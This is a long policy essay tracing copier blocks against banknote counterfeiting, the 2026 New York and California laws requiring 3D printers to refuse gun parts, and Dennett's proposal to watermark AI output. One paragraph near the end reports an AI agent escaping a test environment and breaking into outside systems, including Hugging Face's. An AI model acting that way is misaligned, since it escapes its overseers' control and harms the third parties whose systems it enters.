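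The order of events also supports price, rather than displacement from copiers, as the explanation for the move to inkjets. The 1993 committee foresaw the move when only some of the newest copiers had a detector, because inkjets were becoming so cheap and good. A typical hobbyist counterfeiter of 2005 was about 18 and had been a small child when copiers began to block banknote copying, so one who started on the family inkjet had not been displaced from copiers.

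Some counterfeiters probably did switch from copiers to inkjet printers. Fakes made on copiers were worth $6 million to $8 million in 1992. In 2005, fakes made on copiers and laser printers together came to $2.2 million passed and $0.8 million seized, although there were many more such machines by then. If copier counterfeiting would otherwise have stayed at its 1992 level, and everyone who gave it up switched to inkjets, these switchers would account for $4 million to $6 million of the inkjet notes passed, or at most a fifth. If it would otherwise have grown to $16 million, the same assumption gives almost half. The first estimate is too low if copier counterfeiting would have kept growing, and both are too high if some counterfeiters gave up altogether, as opportunists often do.

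The block may not have caused the fall in copier fakes, either. The redesigned notes of 1996 were harder to copy convincingly, and after October 2004 counterfeiters who had read about tracking dots had a reason to avoid laser machines. Inkjet printers were also beginning to carry blocks, and some would print only about an inch of a banknote before stopping. Yet inkjet notes were still the largest category in 2005, perhaps because the blocks were easy to avoid or because most printers in use predated them.

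Comparing how often owners of blocked and unblocked machines counterfeited could distinguish between these explanations. The Secret Service already examines recovered notes for traces of how they were made and groups those with a common source. If it had recorded the printer models found in arrests and compared them with sales, it could have calculated these rates. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

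## Counterfeiting rates since 1996 and what explains them

Authorities count the counterfeit notes they recover, and these counts cover the years before and after the blocks spread, but nobody has measured how often the owners of blocked and unblocked machines print counterfeit money. Ruth Judson, an economist at the US Federal Reserve Board, gives the fullest American figures in *Estimating the Volume of Counterfeit U.S. Currency in Circulation* (2025). She concluded that probably about 1 in 80,000 notes in the United States is counterfeit, and at most 1 in 40,000. An earlier estimate was 1 in 10,000.

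### Two sets of records

The Secret Service records every counterfeit that people turn in. Judson used only its figures for passed counterfeits, because seized ones never reached circulation or cost anybody money. The value of counterfeits passed in the United States rose from $39.7 million in 2000 to $102 million in 2023, when it was about 30 cents per resident. Currency in circulation more than quadrupled over nearly the same period, from about $540 billion in 2001 to $2.3 trillion.

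The other records come from the Federal Reserve's machines, which check the notes that commercial banks send in. The Federal Reserve has 28 cash-processing facilities, according to the Atlanta Fed (2025). The detection rate is the number of suspected fakes per million notes that the machines process.

| Year to September | Fakes passed in the US ($ million) | Fake $100 notes detected per million processed | Genuine $100 notes, worldwide ($ billion) |
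|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | – | 56.7 | 243 |
| 2000 | 39.7 | 41.3 | 369 |
| 2004 | 43.4 | 21.1 | 496 |
| 2008 | 64.1 | 17.3 | 573 |
| 2012 | 80.6 | 12.3 | 812 |
| 2016 | 81.6 | 11.4 | 1,108 |
| 2020 | 99.6 | 8.4 | 1,504 |
| 2023 | 102.0 | 7.6 | 1,866 |

To estimate the total value of counterfeits from the detection rate, Judson treated the notes that reach the Federal Reserve as a random sample of those in circulation. Nobody knows exactly how many dollars are abroad, so she tried several possible shares. If 40% of the $100 notes were abroad in 2023, about $1,120 billion worth remained in the country, and at 7.6 counterfeits per million notes, $8.5 million of that was counterfeit. If 80% were abroad, the figure is $2.8 million. Smaller notes add about $1.1 million, for a total of at most $9.6 million.

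This is a minimum, because banks remove many fakes before they send notes on. For each fake that the Federal Reserve finds, others in the United States find about 30. Multiplying $8.5 million by 30 gives about $255 million, but Judson considers that far too high. The fakes that shops and banks catch are mostly poor ones, which do not circulate for long.

### How long a fake note lasts

The Secret Service's figure covers a whole year, whereas an estimate of the fakes in circulation refers to a single moment. The value of fakes in circulation equals the value passed per year multiplied by their average lifetime in years. People passed $76 million in fake $100 notes in 2023. If each note lasted one month, about $6 million worth was in circulation at any time (76 ÷ 12). If each lasted three months, the figure would be $19 million.

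For all denominations together, $102 million of counterfeits a year and a lifetime of one month imply that $8.5 million is in circulation, close to the minimum estimated from the Federal Reserve's machines. Judson thinks a lifetime of about a month is realistic because Secret Service investigations suggest that a fake rarely survives more than a couple of transactions. Her best estimate of $15 million corresponds to a lifetime of about eight weeks, and her upper limit of $30 million to about three and a half months.

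The lifetime is the weakest part of the calculation because it is based on investigators' experience rather than measurement. Unreported fakes are another problem. Members of the National Research Council committee admitted they would rather destroy a fake, or keep it as a souvenir, than contact the authorities. If people report only half of the fakes they find, the true flow is twice the reported flow, and Judson's best estimate rises to her upper limit. The council also cited a Secret Service estimate that up to five times as much counterfeit currency circulates as the agency recovers in a year. For 2005 that could have meant about $300 million, far more than Judson's method would give.

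A large hidden stock of counterfeits is unlikely, though, because notes soon reach a bank. Judson and Porter, in *Estimating the Volume of Counterfeit U.S. Currency in Circulation Worldwide*, considered a note that changes hands once a week and has a 90% chance each time of staying outside the banking system. Such a note has a 52% chance of reaching a bank within seven weeks and about a 90% chance within 22. (They give more than 95% for 22 weeks, but that would take 29.) Most notes return sooner, since shops deposit most of their takings every day.

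The older figure of 1 in 10,000, from the same work by Judson and Porter, is not directly comparable with the new one because it covered the whole world and allowed for fakes that lasted much longer. Applying the 2023 lifetime of eight weeks to the $56.2 million in fakes passed in the United States in 2005 gives a stock of about $8 million. If half of the $759 billion then in circulation was in the country, about 1 note in 46,000 was fake. The same calculation gives 1 in 77,000 for 2023. Fakes therefore became about 40% rarer between 2005 and 2023, whereas a fall from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 80,000 would be almost 88%.

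### Good fakes and poor ones

The detection rate for $100 notes fell from 56.7 per million in 1996 to 7.6 in 2023. Nearly three quarters of that fall had happened by 2004, the year the central banks announced the software block, so the block cannot explain most of it. The rate fell by 63% in the eight years to 2004, or about 12% a year, and by 64% in the next nineteen years, or about 5% a year.

Some of the later fall may reflect better screening by banks and shops. In the mid-2000s, people outside the Federal Reserve found five or six fake $100 notes for each one that it found. For fakes of all denominations, the ratio is now about 30 to one. If others catch a larger share first, the Federal Reserve's rate drops even when the number of fakes does not. The Secret Service's figures show a smaller improvement. The value of fake $100 notes passed in the United States rose from about $40 million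 in 2005 to $76 million in 2023, but it roughly halved relative to the value of genuine ones.

The Federal Reserve's detections are also a poor guide to home counterfeiting. It mostly catches good fakes, because a bad $100 note seldom gets past both a cashier and a bank. Quercioli and Smith (2015), in *The Economics of Counterfeiting*, found a partial exception in the lowest-value notes. The Federal Reserve finds a larger share of fake $1 and $5 notes than of fake $50s, probably because hardly anyone looks closely at a low-value note. These fakes are worth very little in total.

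According to Judson, nearly 90% of fake notes of $20 and below are poor copies of the kind made with home equipment. Blocks should have affected this group most, but it has not shrunk. Fakes of $20 and below came to about $7 million in 2002, and fake $20 notes alone to $14 million in 2023. Genuine $20 notes were then worth a little over $200 billion, so people passed roughly $65 in fakes for every $1 million, compared with an average of $72 for 1990 to 2007 in Quercioli and Smith's data. For $100 notes, the rate fell from an average of $81 per million to $41.

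The rate therefore halved for the note that professionals prefer but barely changed for the $20 note, which hobbyists prefer, so the large fall in Judson's headline figures is weak evidence that the blocks worked. The blocks may still have helped, because good printers and scanners became much more common over the same years and the rate for $20 notes might otherwise have risen sharply.

Home equipment had also become the main means of counterfeiting before the software block existed. Quercioli and Smith report that, excluding fakes from Colombia, digital methods accounted for 14% of the fake $20 notes passed in 1995, 88% in 1998 and 98.5% in 2004. These figures add to the doubts about the National Research Council's much lower estimate for 1995.

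### The euro and the Canadian dollar

The dollar's yearly counterfeiting rate is three to six times the euro's. According to the ECB's *Number of counterfeit euro banknotes remains low in 2025* (2026), the authorities withdrew 444,000 fakes in 2025, 20% fewer than the year before, or 14 for every million genuine notes. The yearly figure for the dollar is about $44 in fakes per $1 million of all currency, or about $89 counting only the half in the United States. Judson's 1 in 80,000, or 12.5 per million, is close to the euro figure, but it measures the stock of fakes at one moment rather than a year's finds.

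The comparison is still rough, because Judson's figures are by value and the ECB counts notes. The difference matters little for the euro, because its fakes are worth about 51 euros on average, close to the average for genuine notes. It matters more for the dollar, because Americans use billions of $1 notes, which few people bother to counterfeit, whereas Europeans use coins for such small sums. Foreign circulation also complicates the comparison. About half of all dollars are abroad, but foreign police and banks do not have to report fakes to the Secret Service, which recorded only about $0.1 million passed abroad in 2023.

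The choice of measure can reverse a ranking. The National Research Council praised the dollar for having only 5 counterfeits per million notes, against 65 for the euro, 160 for the pound and 1,000 for the Canadian dollar. But the same report put the value of fake dollars passed in 2005 at $61 million, or about $80 per million dollars of currency, and by that measure the dollar did worse than the euro.

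The euro's counterfeiting rate has fallen by more than three quarters since the council wrote, mainly because there are more genuine notes. The number of fakes withdrawn each year has dropped by only about a quarter, from almost 600,000 in 2004, while the number of genuine notes has risen from about 9 billion to 32 billion. If there had still been 9 billion genuine notes in 2025, that year's rate would have been about 49 per million.

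Canada had a much more serious problem. The Bank of Canada counted about 470 fakes per million notes at the peak in 2004, less than half the figure the council quoted. Many of the earlier fakes were $100 notes that a gang near Windsor, Ontario, made with computer equipment until police arrested its leader in 2001. When fake $100 notes reached 300 per million, as many as 11% of merchants stopped accepting $100 notes, so a small number of counterfeiters with ordinary technology had made even genuine ones harder to spend.

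By 2011 the Canadian rate was below 50 per million. The bank had introduced harder-to-copy notes from 2001 and put a holographic stripe on its $20, $50 and $100 notes in 2004. It also trained shop staff and withdrew old notes faster, and the police set up specialist teams. The plastic notes that Canada now uses came in only at the end of 2011, so they can't have caused the fall. Better notes probably account for much of it, but so many measures were introduced together that their effects are hard to separate.

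An older Canadian episode provides better evidence that note design reduces counterfeiting. Between 1970 and 1976 Canada introduced multicoloured notes one denomination at a time. Quercioli and Smith found that the rate of passed fakes then fell by 93% to 99% from its peak for each of the five denominations in their table. The peaks were spread over six years, each within about a year of the new note's arrival. A general improvement in policing would probably have reduced all five rates at about the same time. The effect was temporary, and it came before colour copiers were common.

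### What the economic models predict

Economists have modelled what happens when a government makes its notes harder to counterfeit. *A model of money counterfeits* (Lengwiler, 1997) describes a contest between a central bank and a single counterfeiter. The bank chooses the note design that minimises the cost of printing plus the public's expected losses. The model predicts either no counterfeiting or a great deal of it, depending mainly on the note's face value.

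Suppose a fake brings in $20 and costs $10 to make. A design that raises this cost to $15 wastes the bank's money, because it makes every genuine note more expensive to produce and still leaves counterfeiting profitable. The bank should either raise the counterfeiter's cost above $20 or not pay for the new design. In practice counterfeiters differ, and a feature that stops a teenager with an inkjet printer may barely affect a professional with a press. That may be why actual rates often lie between Lengwiler's two extremes.

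*Will The New $100 Bill Decrease Counterfeiting?* (Green and Weber, 1996) examines whether a new design can reduce counterfeiting while old notes remain valid, as they do in the United States. In its model, people trade in random pairs and cannot tell a genuine old note from a fake. Government agents can, and they confiscate the fakes they come across and replace genuine old notes with new ones. Anyone whose fake is confiscated must decide whether to pay for another.

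The model has three possible outcomes. Counterfeiting may continue at its old level, stop at once or die out gradually. For it to continue, the share of government agents, S, and the cost of making a fake, c, must satisfy

S × c < (ρ + k) × k × u ÷ (ρ + n + k),

where u is the benefit of buying something, k is the share of traders holding goods, n is the share holding new notes and ρ is the interest rate, which measures impatience. Because S and c appear as a product, doubling the chance of confiscation does as much as doubling the cost of a fake. The right-hand side shrinks as new notes spread, so sellers have less reason to accept a suspicious old one. Green and Weber concluded that confiscation may be an essential complement to new notes.

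A restraint on printers would also raise c for counterfeiters who use them, so the model suggests that such restraints and policing reinforce each other. The gradual fall in fake $100 notes after 1996 fits one of the model's three outcomes. But the other two are that counterfeiting continues or stops at once, so almost any result would have fitted.

Unlike earlier models, Quercioli and Smith's lets counterfeiters choose how good to make their fakes and ordinary people choose how carefully to check notes. New counterfeiters enter until they only break even, which happens when the face value multiplied by the share of fakes that pass equals the average cost of a fake, including the risk of punishment. Quercioli and Smith calculated from American data that a fake $20 note cost at most $9.30 on this measure, which implies that about 46% passed.

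Now suppose that tougher policing adds $2 to the expected punishment for each fake. If quality stayed the same, a counterfeiter would break even only if about 56% of the notes passed. Some counterfeiters would give up, and as fakes became rarer, people would check less carefully, so the remaining fakes would pass more easily. Tougher policing would still reduce counterfeiting, but by less than if people kept checking as carefully. Making notes easier to check has a different effect, because people catch more fakes with less effort.

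The same model explains why so few people check their notes. Each time somebody accepted a $100 note, the expected loss from counterfeiting was only about a quarter of a cent. The model also predicts that cheaper production leads to more fakes and lets more of them pass. That matches the data for the years when digital printing spread. Between 1970 and 1985, police seized about 90% of fakes before they were used, but between 2000 and 2007 they seized only about 20%. The model's prediction that cheaper production improves the quality of fakes fits less well, because most home-made ones are poor.

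Several other models predict no counterfeiting. Shao and Fung (2016), in *Counterfeit quality and verification in a monetary exchange*, objected that this conflicts with the rapid rises in counterfeiting in some countries, and built a model in which it can persist.

### Weighing the causes

Note design is the best-supported explanation for the fall in good fakes. The new American notes began to appear in 1996, when the detection rate for $100 notes was falling fastest, and Canada's experience in the 1970s shows how large the effect of a redesign can be. Judson credits new notes and public education with at least part of the fall, but says nobody can be certain how much each factor contributed.

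Policing improved over the same years. Seizures of fake dollars abroad fell from $350 million in 1995 to $20 million in 2005, after American and foreign police closed large operations in Colombia and Bulgaria. The number of good fakes reaching the Federal Reserve also fell, which makes it less likely that seizures dropped because police were searching less. The National Research Council gave the Secret Service much of the credit for the dollar's low counterfeiting rate. New notes and scanner blocks would have done little against large foreign presses that were already copying the security features.

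Public checking is harder to assess. After a publicity campaign for the new $20 note, recognition of its features reached 85%, according to the council. Anderson and Williams (2007), in *Currency Design in the United States and Abroad*, cite studies suggesting that many people do not know even one security feature of their own currency. Both findings may be true, since people can recognise a feature without being able to name it. In Canada, individuals and businesses detected 78% of fakes, so their attention matters.

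Changes in the use of cash have distorted the rates in both directions. Many new notes, especially $100s, are kept as savings and never spent in shops. They increase the number of genuine notes without giving counterfeiters new opportunities, so the measured rate falls even if shopkeepers see as many fakes as before. Cash also fell from 31% of consumer payments in 2016 to 16% in 2023, according to Federal Reserve surveys. The value of fakes passed rose by 25% over the same period, so the value of fakes per cash payment probably more than doubled.

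There is less direct evidence for the blocks than for any other cause. They do nothing against printing presses, which made many of the good fakes, and the rate for $20 notes has hardly changed since the blocks spread. At most, they may have kept home counterfeiting from growing with the number of printers. That would be worthwhile, but these statistics cannot confirm it.

A better test would use the different dates at which the United States introduced its coloured designs, which were 2003 for the $20 note, 2004 for the $50, 2006 for the $10, 2008 for the $5 and 2013 for the $100. These notes carry the circles that stop many copiers. A new design should reduce both home-made and press-made fakes of that note, whereas the copier block should reduce only the home-made ones. Suppose that in the year after a new design appears, press-made fakes of the note fall from 500 to 400 and home-made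 ones from 1,000 to 600. If the design alone cut both kinds by 20%, 800 home-made fakes would remain, so the further drop of 200 would be attributed to the block.

This method would overstate the block's effect if new features defeat amateurs more easily than professionals, as they probably do. Researchers could check by counting how many fakes imitate each design. Old notes remain valid, so if the block works, home counterfeiters should shift toward copying old designs that lack the mark more than counterfeiters with presses do. Researchers could also compare counterfeiting of currencies with and without the mark, since the same scanners and printers handle both.

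Most of the necessary records may already exist. The Secret Service has records of how fakes were made, and the Federal Reserve has kept separate detection figures for different series of notes. The central banks know which notes contain the mark that image-editing software looks for, and manufacturers know which of their products check for it. But the Secret Service and Federal Reserve data that Judson used are confidential, and her paper groups fakes only as high or low quality, so outsiders cannot distinguish a fake made on a blocked printer from one made on an old copier.

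## Laws requiring 3D printers to refuse gun parts, 2026

The banknote block in copiers is now a model for restricting machines that make objects. A 3D printer makes an object from a digital design, usually in thin layers of melted plastic, and the cheapest printers cost a few hundred dollars. Owners print toys, spare parts and artificial limbs, but some print gun parts. GNET (2024), a research network on extremism and technology, pointed to the copier block as a precedent for firmware that would refuse to print them.

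Makers of 3D-printed guns usually print only the part that would normally carry the serial number and add ordinary components, according to *New York's New 3D Printing Legislation Raises Questions About Feasibility* (2026), an article on the 3D printing news site Fabbaloo. The result is a ghost gun, a weapon that police struggle to trace because it has no serial number.

### The New York law

On 27 May 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first American law requiring 3D printers to block the printing of gun parts. The law, Part C of the New York State Legislature's budget bill *S. 9005--C* (2026), will ban the sale or delivery of any 3D printer without "blocking technology". This means hardware, software or firmware that keeps a printer from starting a job until a detection program has found that the file would not produce a gun or an illegal gun part. Illegal parts include unfinished frames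 and devices that convert a semi-automatic pistol to fire like a machine gun. The ban also covers computer-controlled machines that cut shapes out of solid material.

Unlike a copier, which prints unless it recognises a banknote, these printers would refuse every job until a program had cleared it. A broken detector would therefore stop the printer but not the copier.

The ban's start date depends on several deadlines. Two state agencies and the State University of New York had until 25 August 2026 to convene a working group of experts, though it is not clear whether the group has met. The group has a year to recommend standards, and the state's criminal justice agency then has nine months to issue rules. The ban starts a year after that, which will be May 2029 if everyone takes the full time allowed.

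The requirement may never take effect, because if the group decides that blocking technology is not technologically feasible, the state need not issue any rules until the group changes its mind. The legislature did not define "feasible". It asked for advice on performance standards and on preventing circumvention, but did not mention lawful print jobs that a detector might wrongly refuse.

The state may also build a library of gun designs, including scans of seized weapons, and share it with printer makers, software companies and experts. Every company that writes a detector needs the library, but it must stay secret because a leak would spread the files the state wants to suppress. Another part of the law makes it a misdemeanour to give such files to anyone who does not hold both a state gunsmith licence and a federal firearms licence, unless the sender reasonably believes the recipient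 will not misuse them.

Once the ban starts, the attorney general can ask a court to stop unlawful sales, and anyone harmed by a sale can sue. New York State Senate's *Section 396-EEEE* (2026) also sets a penalty of $5,000 for each product, but only for a "gun industry member". That term covers companies that deal in guns, ammunition, their parts or gun files, so the penalty seems not to apply to a company that sells only printers. Licensed gunsmiths can buy unblocked printers with the attorney general's permission, but schools, hospitals and factories have no exemption. People can keep the printers they own, and the sales ban does not make it an offence to remove a block.

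### California waits for a standard

Legislators in Washington State had proposed a similar ban before New York acted. Writing for EFF, Mir (2026) warned in *Don't Repeat NY's 3D Printing Blunder* that other states might copy New York before its rules had taken effect. California passed its own law, AB 2047, within about three months, but it was much weaker than its sponsors had wanted.

The June version of the bill would have required the state's Department of Justice to publish standards by September 2028 and ended sales of unblocked printers in December 2029. It would also have made it a crime to disable a block in order to make guns. Staff of the California Senate Committee on Public Safety, in an analysis of *AB 2047* (2026), doubted that the department had the technical capacity to write such standards. Legislators later removed both the deadlines and the new criminal offense, as shown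 by the successive versions in CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026).

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 26 September. Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 2047* (2026), the department must check every three months, from July 2027, whether ASTM International has published a standard for blocking technology. ASTM is a private body that writes technical standards. If its standard shows that blocking is feasible, the department has two years to issue requirements, and the sales ban follows a year later. If ASTM has published nothing by July 2029, the department can stop checking.

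Stevenson (2026), in *California Enacts 3D Printing Law With Standards Requirement*, thinks that reliable detection is impossible, so ASTM will never publish a standard and the law will have no effect. But the committee's staff had heard that ASTM expected to publish one a few months before September 2028. If ASTM publishes in June 2028 and the department takes its full two years, the ban will begin in the middle of 2031.

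The amendments also made the bill broader in one respect. The June version exempted printers sold only to aerospace, biomedical, car and engineering companies. The final law exempts only printers used exclusively for making film and stage props, although the department can add exceptions.

### What the recovery figures show

Supporters point to a steep rise in the number of printed guns that police recover. Everytown for Gun Safety, the campaign group that sponsored the California bill, reported a 1,000% increase between 2020 and 2024, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2047* (2026). The count rose from only about 30 guns to 325 across some 20 cities, and some of the increase may reflect police learning to recognise printed parts.

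Police nationwide submitted about 1,600 privately made guns to federal authorities in 2017 and nearly 27,500 in 2023, according to Lieb (2026), *First-of-its-kind law in New York could block 3D printers*. The federal report did not give the number made with 3D printers, and many ghost guns come from kits.

Counting ghost guns of all types, California police recovered three in 2013 and nearly 11,000 in 2021. By 2025 the number had fallen by 37%, to just under 7,000, according to *Newsom Signs 10-Bill Gun Safety Package, Citing State's No. 1 Ranking* (2026), although no printer was required to block gun parts in those years. The state and the federal government both tightened the rules on gun kits in 2022, which probably explains part of the fall. Gun crime was also declining, so police had fewer guns of any kind to recover.

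Printed guns could still become more common while ghost guns overall become rarer, if people switch from kits to printers. Everytown calls printing "the next wave of the ghost guns crisis". Testing for this shift requires separate counts of printed guns, which New York's police must now report to the state, according to *As California Debates AB 2047, New York's Law Targeting 3D Printed Guns*. If they report consistently, New York will have a baseline before any requirement to block gun parts takes effect.

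Arrests give examples of who prints guns. In February 2026 investigators found 27 finished or nearly finished printed guns and two printers in a San Jose teenager's bedroom. Supporters also cite a Santa Rosa case in which police seized 167 guns and three printers, but this is a weaker example because 150 of those guns had obliterated serial numbers, and home-printed guns don't have serial numbers.

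### What a detector has to recognise

A design usually starts as a file that describes a shape. A program called a slicer cuts the shape into layers and turns them into movement instructions, which the printer's firmware carries out. A detector could examine the shape in the slicer, or it could run in the firmware and try to work out the shape from the movements.

EFF argues that printers' own hardware is too weak to check files, so a check inside the machine would require uploading every job to a remote server. Companies would then see whatever their customers printed, including medical devices and equipment for protests. EFF expects many manufacturers to tie each printer to one approved slicer instead, which would stop owners from choosing their own software. A slicer on the owner's computer could probably check files without uploading them, but neither state's law forbids manufacturers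 from collecting or keeping their customers' files.

Harmless objects can look like gun parts. Mir told Lieb that some pipes resemble them, and that an S-shaped wall hook might resemble a part that makes a gun fire automatically. In Techdirt's *New York's New 3D Printing Law, As Written, Is Extremely Harmful And Annoying*, Phillip Torrone of the electronics company Adafruit also named blocks, brackets and gears. Makers of film props and toys would have trouble too, because their products are supposed to look like guns.

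Supporters say the technology is ready. An employee of Physna, an Ohio company that sells software for comparing shapes, told Lieb that geometric search was mature and already in use. Everytown said the technology "already exists". Neither gave an error rate, and the public safety committee's staff could not find any performance standards for such detectors.

The error rate matters because gun parts are a tiny share of what people print. Lieb cites an estimate of more than 3 million 3D printers worldwide. If each printed 100 objects a year and one object in 30,000 were a gun part, there would be 10,000 gun parts among 300 million objects. A detector that caught 90% of the gun parts and wrongly refused one lawful object in 1,000 would block 9,000 gun parts and about 300,000 lawful objects, so about 97% of its refusals would be mistakes. For half of its refusals to be correct, it could wrongly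 refuse only about one lawful object in 33,000.

Volunteers write much of the software that runs 3D printers, and they have no money for compliance testing. Fabbaloo expects small manufacturers to be unable to afford their own detector, so they might have to pay a larger company to check each file or leave the New York market. A sales ban also does little about printers that people build from common parts, which is lawful for hobbyists and for anyone who wants to avoid the block.

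Even the Association of 3D Printing, which supports both states' measures, doubts they will succeed. Its chairman, Bill Decker, told Lieb "it's not going to work" and called the legislation mainly a political statement.

### Constitutional claims

Opponents argue that the laws violate freedom of speech, because a design file can express ideas and a block stops people from printing lawful art. Courts have so far been sceptical of the related claim that gun files are protected speech. In 2026 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered New Jersey's ban on distributing gun files and held that code is inherently functional, so anyone claiming protection must show that their particular code expresses something. A federal court in Florida followed this reasoning in a case about California's restrictions.

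Those rulings may help New York defend its law against sharing gun files, but they do not settle whether a state can require printers to inspect everything their owners print. The judiciary committee's staff thought the answer was unclear, and called putting a limiting device on machines with many other uses "a new step".

Since 2022 the Supreme Court has held that the right to bear arms permits only gun laws that fit the country's historical tradition of regulation. The National Rifle Association argues that making guns at home has been an American tradition since the founding. The committee's staff replied that the Court has accepted conditions on the commercial sale of guns, and that AB 2047 regulates machines rather than guns. Courts may not decide these questions soon, because a judge may refuse to rule on a sales ban until a state has issued the rules that would put it into effect.

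### Can a general-purpose machine refuse one task?

In *3D Printer Surveillance*, Schneier (2026) wrote that the New York proposal had the same flaw as the digital locks on music and films, because both try to keep general-purpose computers from doing specific things. He credited the argument to Cory Doctorow, a novelist and digital rights campaigner, who made it in a 2011 talk and again in 2018.

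Doctorow argues that nobody can build a computer that runs every program except the bad ones, because all programs are sequences of the same simple operations, such as adding or comparing two numbers. He says a manufacturer can only add another program that spies on the owner and blocks some of what they do. Owners will remove it if they can, so the manufacturer has to hide it or lock the machine, and lawmakers come under pressure to punish people for unlocking their own property. Determined users will still get around the restrictions.

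The same reasoning applies to shapes. A printer makes gun frames and brackets with the same movements, so it cannot lose the ability to make one without losing the ability to make the other.

Supporters usually reply that a block need only stop casual users. Farrar, in *"Blueprint Blocking" is New York's New Battleground Against Ghost Guns*, notes that laws have often changed behaviour by removing the easiest option, and that supporters hope the added difficulty will discourage most would-be makers. The printer block also has one advantage in the comparison with music, because each person who wants a printed gun still has to print it on a machine that will accept the job. That advantage shrinks if people share designs or software that the block does not catch.

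The argument that a block is useful even if it stops only casual offenders is weaker for guns than for banknotes, because fewer gun makers are casual. A teenager could copy a $20 note in minutes on the family printer. Someone who prints a gun has to find a design, obtain the other parts and assemble them, and anyone willing to do that may look for a way around a block. One determined maker can also produce dozens of weapons. A block would probably stop some curious teenagers, and preventing even a few shootings would matter a good deal, but nobody has estimated how many printed guns come from people a block would stop.

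GNET suggested a more modest use: schools, libraries and universities could switch on a block in their own slicers. Doctorow's objection hardly applies there, because an owner who wants the block has no reason to remove it. The users would be mostly young or casual, and other people's printers would not have to check anything.

### Banknotes and gun parts as targets

| | Banknotes | Gun parts |
|---|---|---|
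| Who designs the target | Central banks, which can add a mark for machines to find | Anyone, including people who oppose the block |
| How many targets there are | A limited set of notes, many with the same mark | A growing number of designs with no common mark |
| Who has to cooperate | In 1992, 21 makers of colour copiers and printers, and later the makers of a few popular programs | Large and small printer makers, and volunteers who write slicers and firmware |
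| How often the block hits lawful work | Rarely, since few people need a full-size colour copy of a note | Unknown, but many ordinary objects have similar shapes |

The most important difference from banknote detection is that central banks marked their notes so that machines could recognise them, whereas gun designers don't want their designs recognised. Some of them put the name and logo of Everytown, a gun control group, on their designs to mock it, and Everytown sued the websites that hosted the files. Because designers don't add marks to help detection, a detector has to recognise the object itself, and the state has to keep adding designs to its library.

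Fifteen years before the New York law, Fabbaloo (2011) predicted that somebody would try to build a version of the currency block into 3D printers and would fail, because there are far more forbidden objects than forbidden documents.

Among printed gun parts, pistol converters are the most like banknotes as a target for detection, because they have to fit particular pistols, which limits their shape. A detector limited to converters would have fewer designs to recognize and might make fewer mistakes. It would still have to distinguish them from ordinary parts such as hooks and brackets, and it would not detect printed frames.

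The banknote block was also voluntary, so Adobe could hold out for fewer false alarms. A printer maker in New York will have to meet whatever standard the state sets or stop selling there. California's law gives manufacturers more influence, because companies help write ASTM's standards and can argue for a low rate of false alarms or against publishing any standard.

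## The precedents applied to artificial intelligence, 2023 to 2026

A company that runs an AI system can mark whatever the system produces, whereas gun designers will not mark their files for a detector to find. In 2023 the philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that governments require AI companies to mark their systems' output, with banknotes as the model. In an essay in The Atlantic, he warned of "counterfeit people", AI systems that pass for human beings online. According to Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI*, he wanted to outlaw both creating counterfeit people and passing them along.

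Dennett based his proposal on the EURion constellation, the five small circles that stop many colour copiers from reproducing banknotes. Developers would put a similar pattern into AI output, and makers of phones, computers and televisions would install software that interrupted marked messages with a warning. He called for "horrific penalties" for anyone who disabled the marks. His aim, in a passage that Wadler (2023) reproduces in *The Problem with Counterfeit People*, was to match the "limited but impressive" success of keeping counterfeit money "merely in the nuisance category" for most people.

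Dennett overestimated how well the circles on banknotes deter counterfeiting. He thought almost nobody would bother to defeat them, but the National Research Council had judged in 2006 that copy blocks would not stop a determined hacker. Better banknotes and policing also explain more of the fall in high-quality counterfeits than copy blocks do.

Dennett's proposal also differs from banknote marking because it would mark the fake rather than the genuine item. A faithful copy of a banknote carries the central bank's mark even if the counterfeiter doesn't want it to, but anyone who wants to deceive has a reason to remove Dennett's mark or use a system that never adds one. The philosopher Sharadin (2023) compared such a scheme to a law requiring people to label homemade money as homemade. If the labels were easy to remove and nobody could otherwise tell homemade money from real money, a missing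 label would not show that a note was real.

### Dennett's critics

Sharadin also argued that nobody could ever watermark text, because there was "simply nowhere to locate a watermark". But the computer scientist Scott Aaronson had already proposed a way to do it in 2022, and AI companies now use similar methods. Sharadin also objected that an unmarked passage may come from a person or from an AI system whose maker adds no mark, and this objection has held up better.

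Some readers doubted that convincing fake people were the main danger. One, commenting on *Counterfeit digital persons* (Schliesser, 2023), a reply to Dennett, wrote that swindlers on dating apps and dishonest broadcasters already fool people without AI, and that AI only makes fraud slightly more efficient. But efficiency can matter a great deal. If one stranger in 1,000 falls for a trick, a swindler who holds ten conversations a week finds a victim about every two years, while one who holds 10,000 finds ten a week.

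Other harms involve no fake person. In July 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, admitted that an AI agent had escaped from a test environment and broken into outside computer systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Tech Policy Press, 2026). OpenAI had deliberately left safeguards off for the test. Marking the agent's output would not have prevented the break-ins.

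Schliesser, a philosopher who once studied with Dennett, worried more about the remedy than about the deception. He thought fear of deception could push governments into building a surveillance society. Dennett's warnings would work only if phones and computers checked the messages that reached them, including private ones. A copier that checks for banknotes intrudes much less, because few people's private messages go through a copier.

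Schliesser also disputed the history, arguing that counterfeiting mainly hurt the sovereign, who needed control of the currency to tax and spend, and that states stopped executing counterfeiters as power passed to parliaments. This is only partly right, since counterfeits also led some Canadian shops to refuse genuine $100 notes. Tim Worstall, another commenter, distinguished coins made of cheap metal, which cheated whoever accepted them, from good coins struck outside the king's mint, which cost the king his fee. A rule against deceptive AI resembles a ban on cheap-metal coins, but a rule about who may build AI could protect the firms that already have permission.

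American lawmakers have proposed narrower bans than Dennett's. The AI Fraud Accountability Act, listed by the law firm Steptoe (2026), would prohibit digitally impersonating real or imaginary people with intent to defraud. Because it requires that intent, it would not cover satire or fiction. The Artificial Intelligence Scam Prevention Act, in an earlier list by Steptoe (2026), would require people who use AI to emulate a human in phone calls or text messages to disclose it. Neither bill had advanced past introduction when Steptoe listed it.

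### Marking AI output

Europe and California have adopted part of Dennett's idea. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies to mark AI-generated audio, images, video and text so that machines can detect it, as far as technically feasible. People who publish deepfakes must label them. They must also label AI text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply, according to Le360's *Anthropic begins marking Claude-generated content with invisible watermarks*.

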